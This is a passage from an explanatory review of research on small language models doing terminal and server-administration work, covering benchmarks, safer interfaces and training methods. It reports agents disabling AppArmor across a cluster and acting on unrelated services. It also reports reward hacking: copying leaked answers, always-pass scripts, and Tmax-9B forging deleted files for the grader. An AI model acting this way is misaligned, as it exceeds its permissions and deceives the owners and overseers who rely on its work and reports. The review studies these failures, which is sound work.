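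- Claude Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 (once each) turned off AppArmor, a Linux security system, across a cluster of seven machines because one of its rules was in the way.

At most five of the logged runs were affected, or about 1%. Although low for a test, that rate is high for an agent that works every night. The true rate could be higher because some logs are missing and the reviewing model may have missed dangerous commands.

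AI has also caused failures in production. Besides the database that Replit's assistant deleted, Clark and colleagues cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its code controls after outages, including one caused by AI. They cite it as an example of faulty AI-generated code, which is a different risk from an agent issuing commands on a live machine.

Agents can also work on the wrong part of a system. In the overlapping-fault tests, 22% to 35% of the ReAct agent's interventions affected services outside the incident it was handling, depending on the model. Several other methods made no such interventions, though some of them rarely acted.

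### How often does a repair break something that worked?

The best evidence on small models comes from computer networks. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 231 networks with faulty settings. A fault typically changes less than 1% of the configuration but can violate up to half of the network's rules, such as "router A must be able to reach this address". A program simulates the repaired network and counts how many rules the model restored, left broken or newly broke.

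- fix score = restored / (restored + still broken + newly broken)
- regression rate = newly broken / (restored + still broken + newly broken)

Suppose a fault breaks ten rules, and a model restores six of them but breaks two others. Its fix score is 6/12, or 50%, and its regression rate is 2/12, or 17%.

Asadli and colleagues first compared how four models performed when they wrote the whole repair in a single reply and when they worked in an agent loop, where they could open configuration files as needed and make small edits. The loop raised fix scores and lowered regression rates for all four. The open models gained most, with fix scores rising as much as sevenfold and regression rates falling from as high as 34.2% to below 6%.

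They then let Qwen3.5-9B and the closed model GPT-5 mini run the simulation during the repair and undo bad changes. Each cell shows the fix score followed by the regression rate.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop without the simulation | 18.6% / 5.6% | 45.2% / 4.4% |
| Agent loop with the simulation | 20.0% / 2.9% | 40.8% / 1.3% |
| With the simulation and all the information in the prompt | 14.8% / 8.3% | 49.1% / 1.3% |

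Qwen3.5-9B broke roughly one working rule for every three it restored without the simulation, and about one for every seven with it. GPT-5 mini also caused less damage with the simulation but restored fewer rules, perhaps because the warnings made it act more cautiously.

Giving Qwen3.5-9B all the information at the start made it less effective and more harmful, although GPT-5 mini benefited. Qwen's regression rate also rose when it could take more steps. A small model may therefore be safer with a step limit and only the files it needs.

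Qwen3.5-9B had a fix score of only 20% even in its best set-up, so it should not repair a network unsupervised. The other small model, Gemma 4 E4B, scored lower. The test is harder than most administration work because its networks have up to 754 routers and as many as eight faults at once.

### Do narrower interfaces prevent damage?

An interface that accepts only a few kinds of request should leave less room for harm than an open shell. Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, tested this on a simulated network shared by many customers. They kept the model and the task the same and changed only how the agent could act:

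- **Raw shell:** the agent could run any command on a router.
- **Restricted shell:** it could run only configuration commands, and it could restore an earlier saved state.
- **Restricted shell with a blocklist:** it also could not run certain destructive commands.
- **Service requests:** it stated what a customer needed in a fixed format. Ordinary software then made the changes, tested them and reversed them if they failed.

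The agents added a new customer's service, with or without network faults, or made five changes for an existing customer with 25 sites.

| Interface | New service | New service during faults | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Restricted shell | 7 of 20 | 2 of 4 | – |
| Restricted shell with a blocklist | 11 of 20 | 1 of 4 | – |
| Service requests | – | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

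On the five changes, agents using the narrowest interface succeeded every time, while those using the raw shell never did, a statistically significant difference despite the small sample (p = 0.031). Agents with the narrowest interface also used about 42,000 tokens per run, compared with 375,000 for the raw shell. The raw-shell agent typically completed about 85% of the required connections before reaching its 40-step limit.

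No agent caused damage to other customers, even with the raw shell, so neither the narrower interfaces nor the blocklist could reduce it. Bracciale and colleagues credit the network's design, which keeps each customer's traffic in a separate routing table, and the agents' tendency to give up rather than force a change.

Agents with a raw shell didn't damage another customer's service in 30 runs, but this is weak evidence that a raw shell is safe. When an event doesn't occur in n independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 30 runs, that is about one run in ten. The risk would probably be greater on an ordinary server, where one mistaken command can affect every account.

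The main drawback of a narrow interface is that it limits the kinds of job an agent can do. An agent can't repair a failed disk, for example, unless somebody has written a request for that. Such gaps may also be why agents did better with a shell in the office tests by Mak and colleagues. The service requests also succeeded partly because human engineers had already solved the difficult part. Bracciale and colleagues do not name the model they used, so the size of the model behind their results is unknown.

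Better evidence supports isolation, and testing changes before they go live, as protection against damage. The network's separate routing tables may be one reason there was no damage, and access to the simulation about halved Qwen3.5-9B's regression rate without lowering its fix score. An owner can apply both ideas by limiting the agent's account to the directories it needs and trying each change on a copy of the server.

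### Can mid-sized models secure a Linux server?

*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) tested several mid-sized open models on a common administration job, bringing Linux servers into line with a security standard. A scanner lists settings that break the standard, such as loose file permissions. For each setting, the model decides whether a fix is safe to attempt. It then proposes a fix, which two reviewers (separate prompts to the same model) must approve. After the agent makes the change, the scanner tests the setting again. The agent gets up to three attempts per setting.

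A fixed rule excludes anything involving disk partitions or file systems, because a mistake there could erase data or prevent the server from starting. The table shows the share of problems fixed on three virtual machines:

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Small machine | Medium machine | Large machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B / 5B | 30.8% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B / 4B | 27.8% | 38.7% | 59.3% |
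| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25B / 4B | 7.7% | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120B / 12B | 30.8% | 30.5% | 26.0% |

Model size was a poor predictor of success. On the large machine, gpt-oss-20b fixed more than twice as many problems as Nemotron 3 Super, which is almost six times as large. Trinity Large, with 398 billion parameters, fixed only 24.7%. Hamara and colleagues suggest that skill at using tools to gather information matters more than size. The differences between models on the small machine mean little because each model had only 11 to 18 problems there.

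The percentages don't include every problem the scanner found. It found about 250 on the large machine, but the percentages are based on 150. The 110 that gpt-oss-120b fixed are about 44% of the original total, and an administrator would still have to deal with the rest.

Hamara and colleagues measured how many settings passed the scan but did not measure how many other services stopped working. The reviewers are supposed to catch harmful changes, but a model that proposes a bad fix may also approve it when reviewing. For example, a stricter login rule could pass the scan but lock out a backup program that used the old setting. After each group of changes, an owner should therefore rerun the scan and test the programs that depend on the server.

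## How much can training improve a small model?

Training can raise a small model's success rate by nearly half. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to produce Tmax-9B, raising its success rate from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 49.4% to 65.6% on TBLite. Other models gained much less from the same training, and some kinds of training made Qwen3.5-9B worse.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

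In imitation, which researchers usually call supervised fine-tuning, the small model learns from recorded runs by another model, the teacher. Training adjusts the small model's weights to make the teacher's next words and commands more probable at each point in the run. Once the recordings exist, this needs no containers or graders. However, the small model mostly trains on situations the teacher got into, which may differ from those its own mistakes lead to.

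In reinforcement learning, the small model attempts tasks itself and a grader scores the result. Tmax uses a method that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward:

A = r − r̄

Suppose 8 of 32 attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the failed ones. A useless command in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the command that solved the task.

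Reinforcement learning works poorly on a model that almost never succeeds. If all 32 attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 only from 1.5% to 1.9%. Training the model to imitate recorded runs first raised the score to 6.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 13.5%.

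### How Ivison and colleagues trained Tmax-9B

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training tasks. For each task, software drew a value for each of nine attributes: the domain, the type of skill, the specific skills, the role of the person asking, the programming language, the length of the task, the kinds of command, the kind of input file and the kind of grader. One draw might combine system administration with an engineer answering a 3 a.m. alert and a job of 30 to 60 commands. This method spread the tasks almost evenly over nine domains and made them fairly hard. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 49% of its attempts at a sample of these tasks, compared with 92% for an earlier collection from *Endless Terminals* (2026).

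GPT-5.6 Sol then audited all 14,601 tasks. It judged that 76.4% had graders too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% leaked the answer in the container's starting files. It found no fault in 7.7%. It then rewrote graders or removed leaked material in 12,440 tasks. Ivison and colleagues dropped 1,036 other tasks, which left 13,565. They spot-checked that the containers could be built but report no second audit, so some faults probably remain.

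Each training step used 8 tasks with 32 attempts at each, and an attempt could include up to 64 tool calls. Rewards depended only on the final outcome. The model failed every attempt on roughly 40% of the tasks drawn, and the software replaced these tasks with others. In early tests, training was more likely to collapse with 8 attempts per task than with 32. Training usually took one to two days on eight servers with high-end graphics processors. Few owners could repeat this training at home, but anyone can download the finished model.

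Tmax-9B is the saved version, out of five, that scored highest on TBLite, which could inflate its result on that benchmark. When Suvarna and colleagues ran both models themselves, the gain was 13.1 points instead of 16.2 on TBLite, and 9.9 instead of 9.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The published standard errors on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are 1.7 points before training and 1.8 after. The 9.1-point gain therefore has a standard error of √(1.7² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so variation between repeated runs is very unlikely to explain it.

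The scores leave out some of the administration work an owner might care about most. The sandbox could not reliably run four TBLite tasks, including one on inherited access control lists, or a Terminal-Bench task on setting up a web server for Git. The training tasks ran in the same kind of sandbox, so Tmax-9B may have had little practice with accounts and permissions, which are central to the shared finance directory job.

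### Does it matter which tasks the model trains on?

Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in the same way on 12 other collections. The table shows some of the results, with standard errors. SWE-Smith consists of bug fixes, while the others in the table contain terminal tasks.

| Training tasks | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% ± 1.9 | 20.5% ± 1.7 |
| TerminalTraj | 52.5% ± 1.9 | 15.9% ± 1.1 |
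| OpenThinker-Agent | 59.4% ± 2.1 | 22.7% ± 1.6 |
| SWE-Smith | 60.2% ± 1.9 | 27.3% ± 1.5 |
| *Endless Terminals* | 62.0% ± 1.9 | 28.4% ± 1.6 |
| Facet | 61.3% ± 2.1 | 28.8% ± 1.6 |
| Tmax, before repair | 59.8% ± 1.8 | 27.3% ± 1.4 |
| Tmax, after repair | 65.6% ± 2.0 | 29.6% ± 1.8 |
| Tmax method, tasks written by Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% ± 2.0 | 27.3% ± 1.6 |

Tmax has the highest averages, but its lead over Facet and *Endless Terminals* on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is smaller than the standard errors. Training on a poor collection can make a model worse, as TerminalTraj did on the harder benchmark. The choice among the better collections seems to matter less than whether the model gets this training at all.

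The last row is perhaps the most surprising, because Qwen3.5-9B improved by training on about 3,100 tasks that it had written, audited and repaired by itself. Ivison and colleagues suggest that setting up a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku puzzle.

### What does a faulty grader teach?

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to audit an unrepaired version of the Tmax tasks in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*. They found that 35.8% were sound, compared with 7.7% in the audit by GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge a sample without seeing the earlier labels. It confirmed 94 of 105 tasks labeled faulty but only 6 of 15 labeled sound, so the true share of sound tasks is probably below 35.8%.

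These runs show how faulty graders reward bad work and reject good work:

| Task | What the agent did | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a text from a video | Its own version was too inaccurate, so it copied the answer from a file | Pass | The agent could read the answer file |
| Copy the behavior of a program that compares software versions | It noticed that the program accepted everything and wrote a script that always reports success | Pass | The grader used the broken program as its reference |
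| Make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080 | It used exactly that address | Fail | The grader accepted only the setting `listen 8080;` |

Reinforcement learning trains a model to exploit such faults. Suppose 4 of 32 attempts copy a leaked answer and pass, while the other 28 do the work honestly and fail. The attempts that copied have an advantage of +0.875 and the honest ones −0.125, so the model learns to look for answer files. A grader that only checked for `drwxrws---` on the finance directory would likewise teach an agent to stop early.

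Partial credit can also lower a model's scores on outside benchmarks. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues gave half of the reward for the share of tests passed and half for passing them all. The model improved on tasks like those in training but got worse on outside benchmarks. Its runs became shorter, and it often declared the task complete after passing only some of the tests. The same training did improve the benchmark scores of a model that had first imitated a broader set of runs.

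Training can still help when graders are faulty. Training on the unrepaired Tmax tasks raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 6.8 points. Repairing the tasks added another 2.3 points on that benchmark, which could be chance, and 5.8 points on TBLite, which is less likely to be chance.

Yao and colleagues instead discarded doubtful tasks, which left about 3,500. They started with a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained to imitate recorded runs and averaged 12.5% on four terminal benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised its average to 17.7% with 3,500 randomly chosen tasks and to 19.4% with the selected ones. Training on the selected tasks also penalized the model for repeating steps, so filtering may not account for all of the 1.7-point difference.

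### Three other training methods

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* describes Nemotron-Terminal, which was trained only by imitating a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The teacher produced about 226,000 runs on adapted math and coding problems and 264,000 on generated terminal tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* used 100,000 recorded runs for its main model and combined imitation with reinforcement learning for a smaller one.

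Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, changed reinforcement learning so that failed runs teach the model something too. Besides learning from the reward, the model learns to predict what the terminal prints after each of its commands:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + 0.05 × prediction loss

Even a failed run shows what a command does, such as which error it returns when a file is missing. The weight of 0.05 matters because at 0.2, training could collapse, producing runs whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful.

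The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Most come from the Terminus 2 harness, but Tmax used its own, and the Qwen3-32B row for *OpenThoughts-Agent* gives the better score from two harnesses.

| Work | Method | Starting model | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal | Imitation | Qwen3-8B | 2.5% → 13.0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | Imitation | Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 20.2% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | Imitation | Qwen3-32B | 3.4% → 27.4% |
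| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Imitation | Qwen3-32B | 7.5% → 26.2% |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B | 1.5% → 13.5% |
| *ECHO* | Reinforcement learning with output prediction | Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 5.2% |
| *ECHO* | Reinforcement learning with output prediction | Qwen3-14B | 4.3% → 10.8% |
| Tmax | Reinforcement learning | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.0% → 33.0% |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the two models in the *ECHO* experiments reached only 2.7% and 5.2%, so predicting the output roughly doubled their final scores. But it barely helped an 8-billion-parameter model that had already imitated about 15,000 expert runs, which scored 7.9% with output prediction and 7.6% without it. Output prediction may therefore teach some of the same things as imitation.

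The starting model matters more than any of these methods. Without further training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 21.0%, well above Qwen3-8B after training on half a million recorded runs. An owner should therefore look for a newer model before training an older one.

Nemotron-Terminal also reports scores for system administration, which are rare. On the nine tasks in that category, imitation raised Qwen3-8B from 13.3% to 22.2%, Qwen3-14B from 6.7% to 28.9% and Qwen3-32B from 6.7% to 31.1%. These figures are rough because there are so few tasks, but even the best of these models failed more than two-thirds of its attempts.

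### What makes a good example to imitate?

A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest benchmark scores of five possible teachers, but Qwen3-8B learned least from it. Qwen3-8B scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after imitating GPT-5.3-Codex and 8.6% after imitating the weaker GLM-4.7.

Failed runs can be useful training data. Nemotron-Terminal's 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% when trained to imitate all of the runs on generated tasks, and 5.1% when trained to imitate only the successful ones. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, since removing the failures discarded about two-thirds of it. The model may also have learned from the failed runs how to respond to errors.

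Imitation can hurt a model that is already good. In an earlier version of their harness, Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate 327,000 runs from several collections. Its TBLite score fell from 41.9% to 31.3%, while Qwen3-8B rose from 7.3% to 16.4% after the same training. They suspect that the teachers were too weak for the newer model, so they trained Tmax-9B without imitation.

### Do larger models gain as much?

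Ivison and colleagues trained models of four sizes with their method. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1.9% to 5.3%. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.5% to 24.6%, which put it above the 9-billion-parameter model without this training. Qwen3.6-27B's score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.9%.

A strong model can still gain from better tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on only 1,700 expert-built tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code, which has about a trillion parameters, from 67.4% to 82.0% on the same benchmark. This suggests that Tmax's generated tasks were part of the problem, though nobody has shown that the expert-built tasks would help a 27-billion-parameter model as much.

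### Do the gains carry over to other work?

Tmax-9B's lead over the original model, which also appeared in the four-harness comparison, was largest in the harness used for training. These are TBLite scores from Ivison and colleagues:

| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 12.9 |
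| Terminus 2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 8.2 |

The model also improved at other kinds of tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. On AIME, a mathematics competition, its score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because the model learned to use the terminal for geometry problems.

Yao and colleagues tested whether training on only two of eight kinds of task, debugging and systems work, would improve performance on the others. On about 300 new tasks of all eight kinds, the success rate rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, compared with 53.9% after training on all eight. Success on data tasks rose from 29.2% to 47.7% without any training on them. The new tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the results show transfer to other kinds of task but not to the messier conditions of a real server.

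Yao and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. They labeled skills, such as running a test suite or installing a package, in the model's runs before and after training. The same skills were common after training as before, but the model combined them differently on each task. Habits such as checking before finishing predicted success fairly well. Given one solved and one unsolved task, a statistical model based on habits ranked the solved task higher 74% of the time, while one based on skills did so about 55% of the time.

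Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* when they compared single steps. They gave Qwen3-4B and a trained version of it the same partly finished tasks. On coding tasks, the trained version chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time. After a deliberately inserted error, it chose the better step 67.3% of the time and went on to complete 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original.

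The advantage also shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the agents had only a few turns. An owner who sets a tight step limit for safety could therefore lose much of the benefit of training. Better recovery helps little when a single wrong command does permanent damage.

### Does training make more tasks solvable?

Training could teach a model to solve new tasks or make it more reliable at tasks it could already solve. For Tmax-9B, the 32-attempt results on TBLite suggest that training mostly improved reliability. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the trained model solved about five more of the 89 tasks, so it probably learned to solve some new tasks as well.

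Weaker models show a larger increase in the range of tasks they solve after training. Qwen3-14B solved 11 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 at least once in five attempts before Shrivastava and colleagues trained it, and 17 afterward. Its success rate on the tasks it solved at least once also rose, from 35% to 56% of attempts. However, the original model might have solved some of the additional tasks if given more than five attempts.

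Results on tasks outside the terminal are mixed on whether training still helps when a model gets many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt success by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Zhu and colleagues found that, on tasks requiring several rounds of action, trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

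The type of task may explain the difference. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not change the range of pure reasoning problems a model could solve, but widened the range of tasks it could solve when each search depended on the previous one. Imitation training on the same data narrowed the range on those search tasks. Terminal work is more like dependent searches than pure reasoning, which is consistent with the wider range seen on Terminal-Bench.

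### Does the model get better at checking its work?

Tmax-9B was only slightly better than Qwen3.5-9B at picking successful attempts from their logs, so learning to do tasks taught it little about judging attempts. Yao and colleagues gave a model extra reward for inspecting its work before finishing. It checked more often, but its average score did not improve. Although checks were common in successful runs, it seems that a model can learn to run them without learning to choose useful ones. Penalizing repeated steps did help.

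Rewarding only the outcome also gives a model no reason to admit failure. In a Terminal-Bench task about sorting financial documents, Tmax-9B accidentally deleted the originals. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice figures by hand, reasoning that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state". The attempt failed. Ivison and colleagues found one other clear case of cheating in a light check of the trained model's runs. They do not report checking the original model the same way, so it is unclear whether training made this behavior more common.
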